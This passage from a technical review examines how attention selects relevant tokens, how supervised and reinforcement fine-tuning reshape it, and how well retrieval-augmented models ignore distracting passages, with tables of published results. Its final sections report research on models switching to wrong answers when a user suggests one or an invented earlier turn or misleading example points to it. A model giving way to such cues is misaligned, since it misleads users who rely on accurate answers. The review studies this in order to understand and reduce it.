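However, the proof that gradient descent reaches the most useful token from any starting point covers only a single training input in which all the other tokens are equally useful. For larger training sets, Tarzanagh and colleagues prove convergence only when the query starts close enough to the final direction. Even then, the selected token may be only locally optimal, meaning more useful than the nearest competing tokens but not necessarily the most useful token in the input. An attention head that initially gives the most weight to a mildly useful distractor could therefore still select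 it after training.

In another experiment, an image classifier trained for 400 passes over CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, matched the theory. The summary token's attention was spread over the whole picture at first and gradually concentrated on a few distinctive patches, while the combined query and key matrix in the last layer grew in magnitude. But the classifier started from random weights, whereas fine-tuning starts from attention patterns that pretraining has already shaped and usually stops long before any query approaches its limit.

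Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues (2025), in *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens*, extended the analysis to a model that also learns the vectors representing its words. The task is to classify texts as positive or negative. They define the importance of a word $s$ as

$$\alpha_s=\frac{\text{uses of } s \text{ in positive texts}-\text{uses of } s \text{ in negative texts}}{\text{total number of tokens}}$$

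A word like "film", which is about as common in good reviews as in bad ones, has an importance near 0. After one step of gradient descent, each word's vector has moved along the classifier's direction roughly in proportion to its importance $\alpha_s$. The vectors therefore already roughly encode which words matter, though the model's attention doesn't yet give those words more weight.

Next they freeze the word vectors and train the summary token's query. They assume every text contains exactly one relevant word, which appears only in texts with the same label, and that all other words are equally common in both classes. The query no longer has to start close to the solution. If it settles on a direction, it selects the relevant word in every text. It could also select some irrelevant words, but Wu and colleagues prove that it can't select all of them, and that it selects none if the solution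 without irrelevant words has a clearly wider margin than any other.

Even for a training set of two texts with two words each, the proof requires word vectors with more than $10^{44}$ dimensions, but far smaller models behaved much as predicted in experiments on IMDB film reviews and Yelp business reviews. After training, the summary token in both one-layer and two-layer models gave higher scores to words that appeared mostly in one class. However, the researchers had already done some of the selection themselves by removing very common words such as "the" and any token used fewer than 50 times.

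A more serious limit, which they acknowledge, is that the theory covers only how often words occur with each label, not how words relate to one another. "Superb" is relevant to every review in such a dataset. In the contract example, the clause on delivery dates is relevant to some questions and not others, and word counts can't show which.

### What supervised and reinforcement learning would do

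Both analyses use labelled examples and one best token per input. Two later analyses compare SFT with an RL stage, again in models with one layer and one head.

*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) treats planning as finding a route through a network of 100 points. Each sequence gives the start, the target and then the route, so a route from 3 to 9 might read "3 9 3 7 4 9". To choose the next point, the model needs the target and the current point. The vector it is processing already contains the current point, so the attention head mainly needs to attend to the target.

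During SFT on randomly sampled routes, attention to the target rose quickly and then gradually declined, though the target still received most of the attention. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model was overfitting and had begun to use other cues from the training routes. They then continued from the SFT model with two kinds of RL. One was policy gradient, the method underlying PPO and GRPO, which makes the model's own successful routes more probable. The other was Q-learning, which trains the model to estimate the future reward from each possible next step. Attention to the target rose throughout both and passed 95% in Q-learning.

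The methods weren't compared on quite equal terms. The SFT run started from scratch, so it also served as pretraining, and the RL runs began where it ended. The Q-learning model that scored more than 95% also received feedback at each step, including a penalty for moving between unconnected points, while the other RL model received feedback only on whether the whole route was valid. Developers also rarely use Q-learning for language models.

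The paper's mathematics suggests that the data matter more than the method. If a valid route earns a reward of 1 and an invalid one earns 0, the policy-gradient loss is identical to the SFT loss on the valid routes the model has just produced. RL's advantage is that it keeps supplying new routes, whereas SFT reuses the same ones. Without a fixed set of routes to memorize, the model gains less from attending to anything but the target. If this explanation is right, SFT on a constant supply of new routes should also prevent the decline, which would be useful to test.

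In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), each question has several correct answers. Half the tokens in a prompt are clues, each pointing to one correct answer, and the other half are context words that point to a wrong answer. The links between clues and answers are fixed, as if learned in pretraining. Training changes only attention, which starts out spread evenly across the tokens. In the SFT data, one answer to each question is common and the others are rare.

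After one large training step, SFT and RL both take attention away from the context words, so both separate relevant from irrelevant tokens. SFT concentrates nearly all the attention on the clue for the common answer, while RL spreads it evenly over all the clues. The theorem for RL is about the answers, which all become equally probable. The even spread of attention follows from the set-up, because the reward treats all correct answers alike and the clues start with equal scores.

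This matters when a prompt contains only one kind of clue. The RL model answers correctly with a probability close to 1 whichever clue it is, but the SFT model does so only for answers that were common enough in training. If a question has $K$ correct answers, the theorem guarantees that accuracy for answers that make up at least $1/\log K$ of the training examples. For answers that make up less than $1/K$, the SFT model is correct at most half the time. The theorem doesn't cover answers between these thresholds. With 100 answers, the thresholds are about 22% and 1%, so at most four answers could be common enough for the guarantee.

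The even spread of attention under RL may depend on a simplification. Hou and colleagues let RL maximize the exact expected reward in a single step, but real RL estimates the reward from sampled responses over many steps. Wang and colleagues analysed policy gradient with sampling and found that the variety of outputs keeps shrinking even after every training answer is correct. If a model happens to sample one correct answer more often than others, training reinforces that answer more, and the model's attention could narrow as it does under SFT.

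Hou and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on other kinds of reasoning. RL raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT did worse than RL with one response per problem, about as well with as many responses as RL had used (roughly 138,000), and better with a suitable mixture of sources. They did not measure attention in these models, but the scores support the idea that SFT and RL differ largely because of what each trains on. If so, any fixed rule about their effects on attention would be unreliable.

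### When relevance depends on three tokens

Liu and colleagues start from a problem that single-word theories leave out, which is that a word's relevance can depend on several other words. Suppose a document says Alice and Bob are running and Bob is exhausted, and the question is how Bob feels. To recognize that "exhausted" is relevant, a model has to connect it with its subject, "Bob", and with "Bob" and "feel" in the question. If the question were about Alice, "exhausted" would be irrelevant. But an attention score compares only two vectors, one from the reading token and one from the token it reads.

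Liu and colleagues adapt an existing proof to show that, for a model with one attention layer to judge relevance in a text of $n$ tokens, the product of the vector size, the number of heads and the numerical precision has to grow almost in proportion to $n$. They conclude that a limited number of layers can't solve such problems, but this is only a conjecture for models with several layers.

A model with several layers can also get around the problem. An early head can copy "Bob" into the vector for "exhausted". A later head then needs to compare only two vectors, this one and a vector for the question that already combines "Bob" and "feel". LLaMA's circuit for finding objects in boxes works in similar stages. Liu and colleagues accept that a model like Llama-3-8B, with 32 layers, should be able to solve the problem in theory. They intend this part of the argument mainly to explain why small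 retrieval models let irrelevant documents through.

When the question comes after the documents, the causal mask prevents document tokens from attending to it, so the model has to determine the relevance of everything before the question using only the question's few tokens. Putting the question first raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average on five question-answering datasets from 48.1% to 52.3%, and GPT-4o improved on all five. After fine-tuning, the difference between the two orders was only 0.8 points for the Llama model.

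### The theorem about relevant tokens

The argument against fine-tuning itself rests on their Theorem 4.1. It compares fine-tuned attention with an ideal in which irrelevant tokens get nothing and the relevant tokens keep their original proportions. Let $u_j$ be the amount that training adds to the score of token $j$. If the attention on every relevant token is to come within a fraction $\epsilon$ of the ideal, then

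$$\max_{\text{relevant}}u_j-\min_{\text{relevant}}u_j\;\lesssim\;\ln\frac{1}{1-\epsilon}$$

For 10% accuracy, the right-hand side is about 0.1. Training must therefore raise the scores of all relevant tokens by almost the same amount.

For example, suppose two relevant tokens score 2 and 1. The first gets $e^{2-1}$, or 2.7, times as much attention as the second. To lift both above the irrelevant tokens, training adds 5 to the first score and 4 to the second. The scores are now 7 and 5, and the ratio is $e^2$, or 7.4. The second token's share of the attention the two receive together has fallen from 27% to 12%, even though its score rose by 4. If the answer depends on combining the two tokens, the model may now use too little of the second. Adding 5 to both scores would have kept the ratio at 2.7.

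The published proof considers a special case and drops a term that isn't always small, but a short calculation confirms the main point. Fine-tuning multiplies each relevant token's share by $e^{u_j}$ and a factor common to all tokens. If every share stays between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$ times its ideal value, the largest and smallest $u_j$ can differ by at most

$$\ln\frac{1+\epsilon}{1-\epsilon}$$

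This is 0.2 for 10% accuracy, about twice the published limit but still small.

The theorem gives a condition that a good update must meet, but it doesn't prove that no update can meet it. For a single input, such an update usually exists. In Llama-2-7B each key has 128 dimensions, so the keys of 100 tokens can all be linearly independent. If they are, there is a direction $b$ for which $b\cdot k_j$ is 5 for every relevant token and 0 for every other, and a rank-one change to the query matrix can add exactly those amounts to the attention scores. Finding one update that works for all inputs is harder, and depends on whether relevant tokens share some feature that others lack. Earlier layers can supply that feature.

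The theorem also doesn't restrict inputs with one relevant token, because a single token has no proportions to change. Tarzanagh and colleagues select one token per input, and Wu and colleagues assume that only one is relevant, so their results don't contradict Liu and colleagues'. The disagreement is about tasks that need several parts of the input at once.

Even for those tasks, preserving the original proportions may be the wrong goal. The base model's attention wasn't trained for the new task, and fine-tuning may improve performance by changing how much attention each relevant token gets. Liu and colleagues reply that filtering and reasoning need different information, so a model trained to do both in the same place will do each less well. That is plausible for a single head, but they concede that one head could filter while another reasons. They argue that fine-tuning can't create this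 division in existing models without making them forget other things. They don't test this, and the work on retrieval heads found that pretrained models already have specialised heads.

### A nonlinear update and its results

Their remedy passes the update $x$ to each attention score through a function that is steep near zero and then levels off:

$$g(x)=\begin{cases}\max(\xi\tanh x,\;x) & x\ge 0\\ \min(\xi\tanh x,\;x) & x<0\end{cases}$$

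With $\xi=5$, updates of 5 and 4 both become almost exactly 5, which keeps the ratio in the example at 2.7. A small negative update of −0.5 becomes −2.3, so even a weak sign that a token is irrelevant lowers its score considerably. Updates larger than $\xi$ pass through unchanged, so the model can still rank highly relevant tokens. In practice the researchers use a smoothed version of the function, which protects the proportions less well. It raises the ratio in the example to about 4.0, roughly midway between full protection and no protection on a logarithmic scale.

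They tested this on three instruction-tuned models and five question-answering datasets. In the main test, each prompt contained the documents with the answer and three distracting search results. In a harder test, each prompt contained only the top five search results, whether or not these included the answer. The table gives the average percentage correct.

| Model | Documents | Untuned | LoRA | LoRA with nonlinear update |
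|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | With answer | 50.2 | 72.0 | 74.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | With answer | 59.8 | 70.9 | 72.3 |
| Mistral-7B | With answer | 58.4 | 72.3 | 74.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Search results only | 24.7 | 40.7 | 42.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Search results only | 23.2 | 36.6 | 39.1 |
| Mistral-7B | Search results only | 31.5 | 44.1 | 45.7 |

The first row averages results from prompts with the question before the documents and prompts with it after, while the other rows use only prompts with the question first. The nonlinear update raised scores by 1.4 to 2.5 points in every row. It also added 1.8 to 2.2 points when the researchers trained all the weights instead of using LoRA. The gap in attention between tokens containing the answer and other tokens was also wider with the nonlinear update. Some of the gain for Llama may come from using the reported scores to choose the best of four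 values of $\xi$, though the lowest value still beat ordinary LoRA by 1.0 point.

But ordinary LoRA had already gained 21.8 points in the first row, about ten times what the nonlinear update added. Such a large gain would be surprising if the structure of attention prevented a fine-tuned model from using relevant documents among distracting ones. Ordinary LoRA also took Llama from about 53% to 96% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, the kind of task where disturbing the proportions ought to hurt most.

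Some of the LoRA gain may not come from better selection. Each model was trained on thousands of questions from the dataset it was tested on, so it may have learned what that dataset's answers usually look like. The study didn't compare these models with ones trained on the same questions without distracting documents, so it can't separate this effect from better selection. The results fit a modest version of the argument, in which uneven updates lower scores by a few points and a better-shaped update recovers some of them.

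### Longer inputs

Length is a more definite limit on selection. After training, the relevant token in the 100-token example scores 6 and has 80% of the attention. Add irrelevant tokens that score 0 until there are 10,000 tokens in all, and its share becomes

$$\frac{e^6}{e^6+9{,}999}\approx 4\%$$

The head and the relevant token have not changed. To get back to 80%, the relevant token's score has to rise by $\ln(9{,}999/99)$, or about 4.6. It has to rise by about another 4.6 for each further hundredfold increase in length.

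*Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) gives an exact formula for this decay in a head that looks for a token a fixed distance back. For an input of $L$ tokens, the target's share is

$$\frac{1}{1+(L-1)\,\bar r}$$

where $\bar r$ is the average attention on the other tokens relative to the target. If $\bar r$ stays constant, 1 divided by the share grows in a straight line with length. Measurements from trained models fitted such a line well, with $R^2$ between 0.91 and 0.94. The target still received more attention than any other token in longer inputs. A head can therefore keep pointing at the right place while reading less and less from it.

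*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) gives a more general result. It proves that the attention scores in a trained transformer with a finite vocabulary lie between two fixed limits, $m$ and $M$. No token's share of the attention over $n$ tokens can then exceed $e^{M-m}/n$, so every share shrinks towards zero as the input grows. Whatever weights training produces, a head that reads the whole input will therefore lose its sharp focus once the input is long enough. In a small experiment, a model trained on sets of up to 16 items spread its attention more evenly as the sets got larger.

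The proof doesn't show how long an input has to be before this matters. If a head scores the relevant token 20 points above the others, that token gets 99.8% of the attention among a million tokens, but with a lead of 6 it gets 0.04%. Liu and colleagues measured the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles of attention scores in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found it was mostly about 6. The highest score can be well above the 90th percentile, so this doesn't show the largest lead a head can achieve, but it suggests dilution could affect real models at ordinary lengths.

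Fine-tuning can raise the scores, so the theorem doesn't rule out training a model to handle 10,000 tokens, or a million. But a model that succeeds on short inputs may still fail on longer ones. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) reaches the same logarithmic requirement and considers whether a model could compensate by writing out more reasoning before it answers. With fixed weights, the extra tokens barely help unless one of them attends to the relevant material and copies it, so that later tokens can read the copy. The paper instead proposes updating the queries for each new input, which is a form of brief fine-tuning at the time of use.

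Larger leads can cause a problem when several tokens are relevant. *SSA* (2025) shows that once the gaps between scores are large, softmax puts nearly all the weight on the highest one, which hurts performance on tasks that require looking at many tokens. The effect depends on how training creates the lead. If training triples the length of the query, relevant tokens that scored 2 and 1 now score 6 and 3, and the ratio between their attention weights rises from 2.7 to 20. If it adds the same amount to both scores, the ratio doesn't change. Liu and colleagues' condition therefore matters more for longer inputs, because the scores have to rise further and any unevenness in the increase can become larger.

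## Does training on distracting material teach a model to ignore it?

Liu and colleagues' experiment did not show how much of the gain from training with distracting documents came from better selection of relevant text. Researchers can measure this by fine-tuning copies of a model on the same questions and varying only the accompanying passages. One copy gets passages that contain the answer, another gets a mixture of those and distracting passages, and a third gets none. They then test each copy with the right passages and with distractors.

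The copy trained without passages has learned the answer format, so its score on questions without passages measures how well the model can answer from memory. A model that ignored distractors completely should match that score when its prompt contains only the question and distractors.

### Right passages only, or a mixture

Shen, Blloshmi and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing "Implicit" Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, ran this experiment on chat models in three sizes of Vicuna and two of Llama-2. For each of five question-answering datasets, they used about 3,000 questions for training and 200 for testing. The distractors were usually on topic, because they picked each one from the question's top ten search results, choosing the result that shared the fewest words with the answer. In the prompt, they warned the model that the passage might not help and told it to use its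 own knowledge in that case. They scored responses by recall, the fraction of the correct answer's words that appeared in the response.

When the models received the right passage, training on right passages raised average recall from 55% to 71%. The table shows recall when they received only distractors, averaged over the five models after full fine-tuning.

| Questions | Before tuning | Right passages only | 20% distracting | 50% distracting | No passages in training or test |
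|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (AmbigQA) | 36 | 15 | 38 | 42 | 46 |
| Science (SciQ) | 43 | 30 | 53 | 55 | 59 |
| Amazon products (ePQA) | 44 | 42 | 50 | 53 | 53 |
| Conversations (TopiOCQA) | 23 | 23 | 36 | 38 | 45 |
| Several reasoning steps (MuSiQue) | 9 | 6 | 11 | 12 | 19 |

Training only on right passages made the models rely on whatever passage they were given. On general knowledge, their recall fell from 36% to 15%, although they could reach 46% from memory. Making just a fifth of the training passages distracting more than reversed this drop, and making half of them distracting brought the models to within about four points of the reference on the first three datasets. The models recovered fully on product questions, but this means little because most of those questions have yes-or-no answers and a score of 53% is close to guessing.

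The models could still use useful context. When half the training passages were distracting, average recall on right passages was 71%, even though the models had seen only half as many examples of a right passage.

Shen and colleagues also conclude that LoRA protects models better than full fine-tuning when all the training passages are right. On general knowledge, that advantage comes from two of the five models, whose scores with distractors barely changed. The other three fell to between 8% and 13%, much like the fully fine-tuned models.

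Training on correct passages increased the model's reliance on the prompt, whereas Goyal and colleagues found that such training eventually reduces it. But 3,000 examples in batches of 64 make only about 47 training steps, which could fall within the early rise that Goyal and colleagues observed. The tests also differ, since one uses passages that contradict a known fact and the other uses passages that lack the answer.

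A more important limit is that every prompt contained either relevant passages or distracting ones, never both. The models learned when to ignore the whole context, which is easier than finding one useful passage among several. Training and testing also used the same kind of question and distractors from the same search method.

### What a thousand examples can do

An earlier experiment used less data and more varied distractors. Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023), in *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, fine-tuned Llama-2-13B on at most 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. For two of the datasets, the model broke each question into smaller ones and received a passage for each. During training, every passage was equally likely to be the top Google result, a low-ranked result (around ninth) or the top result for a different question.

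Before training, passages meant for a different question lowered the model's scores by more than ten points on average. The table gives average scores on the three datasets after training. The model averaged 48.7 when trained and tested without passages.

| Passage in the test | Trained without passages | Trained on top results | Trained on the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top result | 58.2 | 60.7 | 60.9 |
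| Low-ranked result | 48.1 | 50.1 | 50.5 |
| Result for a different question | 46.0 | 45.3 | 48.4 |

Training on the mixture brought the model almost level with the reference on passages for a different question, without hurting its performance on useful passages. Compared with training on top results, though, it improved performance by 3.2 points on the distractors that are easiest to recognize and only 0.4 on low-ranked results, which look more like evidence. These differences are much smaller than in Shen and colleagues' experiment, perhaps partly because top search results don't always contain the answer, so training on them already exposes the model to some distractors.

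To test transfer, Yoran and colleagues trained on the two datasets with multi-step questions and tested on two others. On Bamboogle, another set of multi-step questions, the model trained on the mixture scored 43.6 when given passages for a different question, compared with 38.4 for the model trained on top results. On Fermi, which asks for rough numerical estimates, the two models scored 27.6 and 27.9. Training may also have reduced general ability somewhat. Given the top result, the untuned model scored 68.0 on Bamboogle with a few worked examples in its prompt, while the model trained on the mixture scored 64.7 with one example. Bamboogle has only about 120 questions, so a gap of three points is about four questions.

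They also tried a filter that doesn't require training the main model. A small separate model checks whether the passage supports the answer, and if it doesn't, the system uses the main model's answer without the passage. This prevented almost all the harm from unrelated passages but also discarded many useful ones. On 2WikiMQA, a set of multi-step questions, the filter lowered the untuned model's score from 56.0 to 39.9 when given top search results.

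A passage can help without containing the answer, so a strict filter will always discard something useful. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) gives the example of a sentence about the primary language of Russia, which can steer a model towards the right answer to a related question. It also found that even a single random word in the prompt makes a model more likely to produce that word. Yoran and colleagues observed both copying and subtler interference. When a low-ranked passage led the model to a wrong answer, that answer appeared in the passage 77% of the time, compared with 37% for passages about a different question. Teaching a model not to copy from distractors would therefore not prevent many of the errors.

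### One right document among several

In *RAFT*, Zhang, Patil and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on questions, each with one relevant document and four distractors in the prompt. The model learned to quote the text it relied on and reason from it before answering. The researchers left the relevant document out of some examples to make the model memorize the answer. The best share of examples with the relevant document ranged from 40% to 100%, depending on the dataset.

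The gains look very large. On HotpotQA, the model trained on distracting material scored 35.3%, compared with 4.4% for a model trained only on questions and answers and then tested with documents. On a test of writing calls to software from the Hugging Face library, the same two models scored 74.0% and 42.6%, respectively.

Much of this improvement has other explanations. A model trained the same way but without the written reasoning scored 25.6% on HotpotQA and 59.1% on Hugging Face. The model trained on questions and answers alone scored 61.1% on Hugging Face with no documents, so training with distractors but without written reasoning was no better there than memorizing. On a similar test for another software library, Torch Hub, the full method scored 85.0% and the memorizing model 84.9%. Zhang and colleagues wanted a model that knows one collection of documents well, so they tested only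 on the collection used in training. This makes sense for a company's internal assistant, but it can't show that a model has learned to ignore distractors in general.

A separate experiment better isolates the effect of distractors by varying their number in training. Models trained only on relevant documents did worse than models trained with some distractors. One distractor worked best for HotpotQA and three for Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Training with distractors also made performance vary less with the number of test documents.

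### Why special training helps newer models less

By 2025, researchers had developed more elaborate ways to make models robust to bad search results. Some chose the training passages carefully, as Yoran and colleagues did, while others changed the training loss. Ding, Tao and colleagues (2025) asked in *Revisiting Robust RAG* whether these methods still help as models improve.

One of the methods they tested gives each question several kinds of passage and penalizes the model if its loss varies among them. If $R_e$ is the average loss with passages of kind $e$, training minimizes

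$$\sum_{e=1}^{m} R_e+\beta\,\mathrm{Var}(R_1,\dots,R_m)$$

where a larger $\beta$ puts more weight on doing equally well with good and bad passages. A perfectly even model isn't necessarily a good one, because it could reach zero variance by never reading the passages. The first term discourages this, since reading the useful passages lowers the loss.

The table gives the share of answers that matched the expected wording exactly, averaged over four datasets. Every test prompt contained the top five search results.

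| Training | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 | 34.8 |
| Passage with the answer, if the search found one | 39.3 | 46.0 |
| Random choice from the search results | 41.1 | 48.3 |
| Passage for a different question | 39.8 | 45.9 |
| Yoran and colleagues' mixture | 40.7 | 47.8 |
| Variance penalty | 46.7 | 46.9 |

The variance penalty scored 5.6 points higher than randomly chosen search results in Llama-2 but 1.4 points lower in Llama-3. Ding and colleagues conclude that stronger models need less elaborate training. The Llama results fit this conclusion, but the Qwen results don't support it, because the penalty was already slightly worse than random passages in the older Qwen model. The Llama-2 advantage also shrinks to 3.7 points without WebQuestions, a dataset with only 278 test questions.

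They offer several possible reasons. Before any of this training, Llama-3 was more confident in its correct answers to HotpotQA questions than in its wrong ones (97.5% and 91.3%), whereas Llama-2 was slightly more confident when wrong. But Llama-2 got only 3.3% of those questions right, so the comparison may reflect trouble with the answer format as much as poor judgement. They also present a heatmap for one question, in which the middle layers attend mainly to the document with the answer after either simple or elaborate training. They acknowledge that the mechanism is unclear.

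The fourth row of the table suggests another reason. A passage for a different question can't teach a model to find the answer in a passage, yet training on such passages improved Llama-3 by 11.1 points, almost as much as training on passages with the answer. Most of the gain must therefore come from something all these methods teach, probably how to give the short answers used in the datasets. If Llama-3 could already use search results fairly well, a special method could add little. Its earlier training may have included similar material, though the study doesn't test this.

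Results on other datasets support this. Llama-3 trained on HotpotQA with random search results averaged 41.6% on the other three datasets, up from 38.6% before training. When Ding and colleagues trained it on each of those datasets separately, it averaged 52.4%. So only about a fifth of the gain carried over, even though the task and the search engine were the same. Exact-match scoring marks a correct answer wrong if its wording differs from the expected answer, which may account for much of the rest of the gain.

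The models in the table were trained with one passage per question and tested with five, so their gains persisted when the input became modestly longer. But each passage had only 100 words, and success on 500 words is weak evidence of success on many thousands, where dilution is much greater.

### Naming what to ignore

All these methods leave the model to work out what is irrelevant. *Focus on This, Not That! Steering LLMs with Adaptive Feature Specification* (Lamb, Davies and colleagues, 2024) describes Focus Instruction Tuning, which instead trains the model to follow an instruction that names a feature to use or ignore.

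In one experiment, the model had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or neither. The sentences came from government documents, fiction or travel writing, and the researchers assigned one of the three labels to each genre. The correct response then depends on the instruction:

$$\text{target}=\begin{cases}y & \text{if told to use the meaning or ignore the genre}\\ y_s & \text{if told to use the genre}\end{cases}$$

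Here $y$ is the true label and $y_s$ is the label assigned to genre $s$. During training, each genre appeared equally often with each of the three true labels, so a model could not predict the true label from the genre. In some tests, the genre's assigned label matched the true label 90% of the time, and in others only 10%.

Lamb and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Vicuna-13B in this way. All three followed the instructions much more accurately than models trained on the same examples without the instructions. They also judged meaning with over 80% accuracy on three genres absent from training. They did badly when instructed to use one of those new genres, as they should, because their training didn't include which label went with it.

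Transfer was also good on BBQ, a set of questions in which a social stereotype suggests one answer and the text may support another. The researchers trained models on six kinds of stereotype, and the models did about as well on three kinds left out of training. This is better evidence of a general skill than success on new examples of a familiar distractor. But the new stereotypes appear in questions of the same form. The prompt also names each one, whereas someone who gives a model ten search results usually doesn't know what to tell it to ignore.

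The training had little measured effect on general ability. GPT-4o's ratings on 500 ordinary instructions changed by at most 0.06 on a five-point scale. Accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU fell from 30.4% to 29.6% for Llama and from 29.4% to 29.0% for Mistral. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the MMLU scores had little room to fall even if the training had done a lot of damage.

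### Distractors in reasoning problems

A model that can ignore irrelevant material in ordinary search results may still be distracted by it elsewhere. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, built arithmetic word problems from networks of quantities. They fixed the steps that lead to the answer, then attached quantities that the answer doesn't need. For example, a problem might ask for the number of meat markets on a campus and also describe its seafood shops. The distractors are worded like the relevant facts, so a model can reject them only by working out which quantities the answer depends on.

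On five-step problems, Grok-3-Beta got every step right 43% of the time with one distractor and 19% with fifteen. GPT-4.1 fell from 26% to 2%. This measure is strict because a single wrong equation counts as failure, and the accuracy of the models' final answers fell less.

Yang and colleagues found that fine-tuning smaller models on problems with many distractors made them more robust, including on problems unlike those in training. But models trained on problems with two to seven steps did much worse on problems with more steps. Learning to ignore irrelevant quantities in short problems was evidently not enough for the models to keep track of relevant ones in longer problems.

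Lee, Jo and colleagues (January 2026) ran a broader test in *Lost in the Noise*, adding distractors to 11 datasets that cover search, reasoning, alignment and tool use. The distractors were random documents, unrelated chat histories or "hard" passages that a language model wrote to resemble the question without helping to answer it. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 80% without distractors, 74% with random documents, 67% with unrelated chats and 57% with hard passages. The open model gpt-oss-120b fell from 75% to 60% with hard passages.

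These are ordinary averages of the published scores. Lee and colleagues report falls of up to 80%, but they use the harmonic mean, which drops steeply when any one score is near zero. The 80% fall was for an 8-billion-parameter model that scored 0.8% on one test. Its ordinary average fell by 45%.

The damage also depended heavily on the task. With hard passages, Gemini's score fell only from 88% to 83% on a mathematics contest, but from 87% to 37% on MuSiQue. A contest problem contains everything needed to solve it, so added text is clearly unnecessary, while a MuSiQue question depends on outside facts that a hard passage might appear to supply. If any hard passages contain false statements, the test also partly measures factual accuracy.

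Strong reasoning models were still easy to distract in early 2026, at least with material written for the purpose. But all the models in the test date from 2025, and the leading models are now considerably more capable. They may also be harder to distract, though scores on benchmarks without distracting material can't establish this. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average in the test when there were no distracting passages, yet its score fell more than gpt-oss-120b's when hard ones were added.

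### Rewarding the right source

Lee and colleagues also trained three smaller reasoning models on a new dataset with the same kinds of distractor. They compared SFT with two versions of GRPO. One rewarded only the correct answer. The other also rewarded the model for copying or paraphrasing the useful part of the prompt inside special tags, and a second language model judged whether the first had picked the right text. The table gives the ordinary average over the 11 datasets with hard passages.

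| Model | Before training | SFT | RL on answers | RL on answers and source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 34.4 | 25.2 | 40.8 | 42.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 26.8 | 34.7 | 39.7 | 42.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 50.3 | 33.7 | 50.8 | 52.7 |

SFT on distracting material made both Qwen models much worse, unlike in the earlier experiments with chat models. Lee and colleagues attribute this to forgetting. The Qwen models had already learned to reason at length, and imitating responses from another source may have disrupted that. One would have to compare this with SFT on the same responses without the distractors to show that the distractors caused the decline.

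RL that rewarded only the answer helped the two smaller models but did almost nothing for the largest. Rewarding the source as well added another 2 to 3 points for each model. Unlike the answer reward, the source reward depends on which text the model picked out. It also reduced the share of responses during training whose reasoning followed a distractor. The paper reports that this reward improved Qwen3-4B's score with random documents by 55% over the untrained model. That figure seems to be a miscalculation, because the individual scores give 25% by the same method.

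Some of the improvement probably comes from better reasoning rather than better selection of relevant input. After RL on answers, Qwen3-4B's score on the mathematics contest rose from 14% to 27% with hard passages and from 19% to 28% with random documents. A model that had simply become better at mathematics would be expected to reach similar scores in both conditions. Lee and colleagues report that the source reward also improves performance without distractors, which makes it harder to tell how much of the gain is robustness.

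The gains carried over to tasks outside the training data, which most of the earlier studies didn't test. It is unclear whether they would also carry over to new kinds of distractor. The random documents and chats in training came from different collections than those in the test, but the researchers generated the hard passages for both with the same procedure, so a model could have learned to recognize the passages' style.

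## Do changes in attention cause the changes in behaviour?

Training with distractors can make a model's answers more robust, but most experiments on it measured only the answers. Studies that also measure attention usually compare it before and after training. If attention to relevant text and accuracy both rise, the change in attention may have improved the answers, the change in the answers may have altered attention, or a change in an MLP may have produced both.

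Gupta, Zhang and Jin found an example of this last possibility in *Many Biases, One Circuit* (October 2026), their study of why models follow misleading hints in multiple-choice questions. Certain heads seem to read the hint, because they often attend most strongly to the letter of the option it names. But on prompts without a hint, the same heads still attended most to that letter on 22% to 47% of the questions where the model was about to choose it, and on only 4% of those it was about to answer correctly. Some of this attention therefore reflects an answer that is already forming.

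The size of a change in attention is no better a guide to its effect on behaviour. Li and colleagues found that the layers whose attention changed most were not the ones that mattered most. They also found that attention changes were spread more widely across the network, and that many layers contributed almost nothing to the task.

### Changing attention on purpose

To find out what attention causes, researchers have to change it and keep as much as possible of the rest the same.

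Activation patching, which Chen and colleagues used to find the opinion heads, replaces an internal value with the one from another prompt or model. If patching a head with its output from a prompt without the hint brings back the correct answer, the hint was acting at least partly through that head. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that conclusions can change with the metric and with how the prompt is altered, and that some alterations may push a model into abnormal behaviour. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) is therefore a little too strong in describing patching, unlike tools that only observe a model, as a basis for definitive causal claims. Patching a head's output also can't separate the effect of where the head reads from the effect of what it copies, because the output combines both.

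Attention knockout is more specific. It sets chosen attention weights to zero, such as those from the answer to the hint, and rescales the others to sum to one. This tests whether a model depends on a particular connection, but not whether training changed that connection.

A swap between checkpoints tests that. Two versions of a model, saved before and after a stage of training, process the same prompt. One of them then runs again with the other's attention weights in some layers, so that a head's output at token $i$ becomes

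$$\sum_j a^{\text{other}}_{ij}\,v^{\text{own}}_j$$

before the usual output matrix. Everything else still comes from the model's own weights. If training changed behaviour by changing where those heads read, the swap should make each version behave more like the other. Restoring the original attention matrices, as in the RankLLaMA ablations, also undoes changes in what the heads copy.

### Eight heads behind four kinds of cue

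Gupta, Zhang and Jin define a cue as text that points to one option without giving real evidence for it. They used four kinds: a user's suggestion ("I think the answer is B"), an invented earlier turn in which the model chose the wrong option, an irrelevant detail about that option, and a worked example that repeats the question with a wrong label. They studied cases where a model answers correctly without the cue but switches to the wrong option with it.

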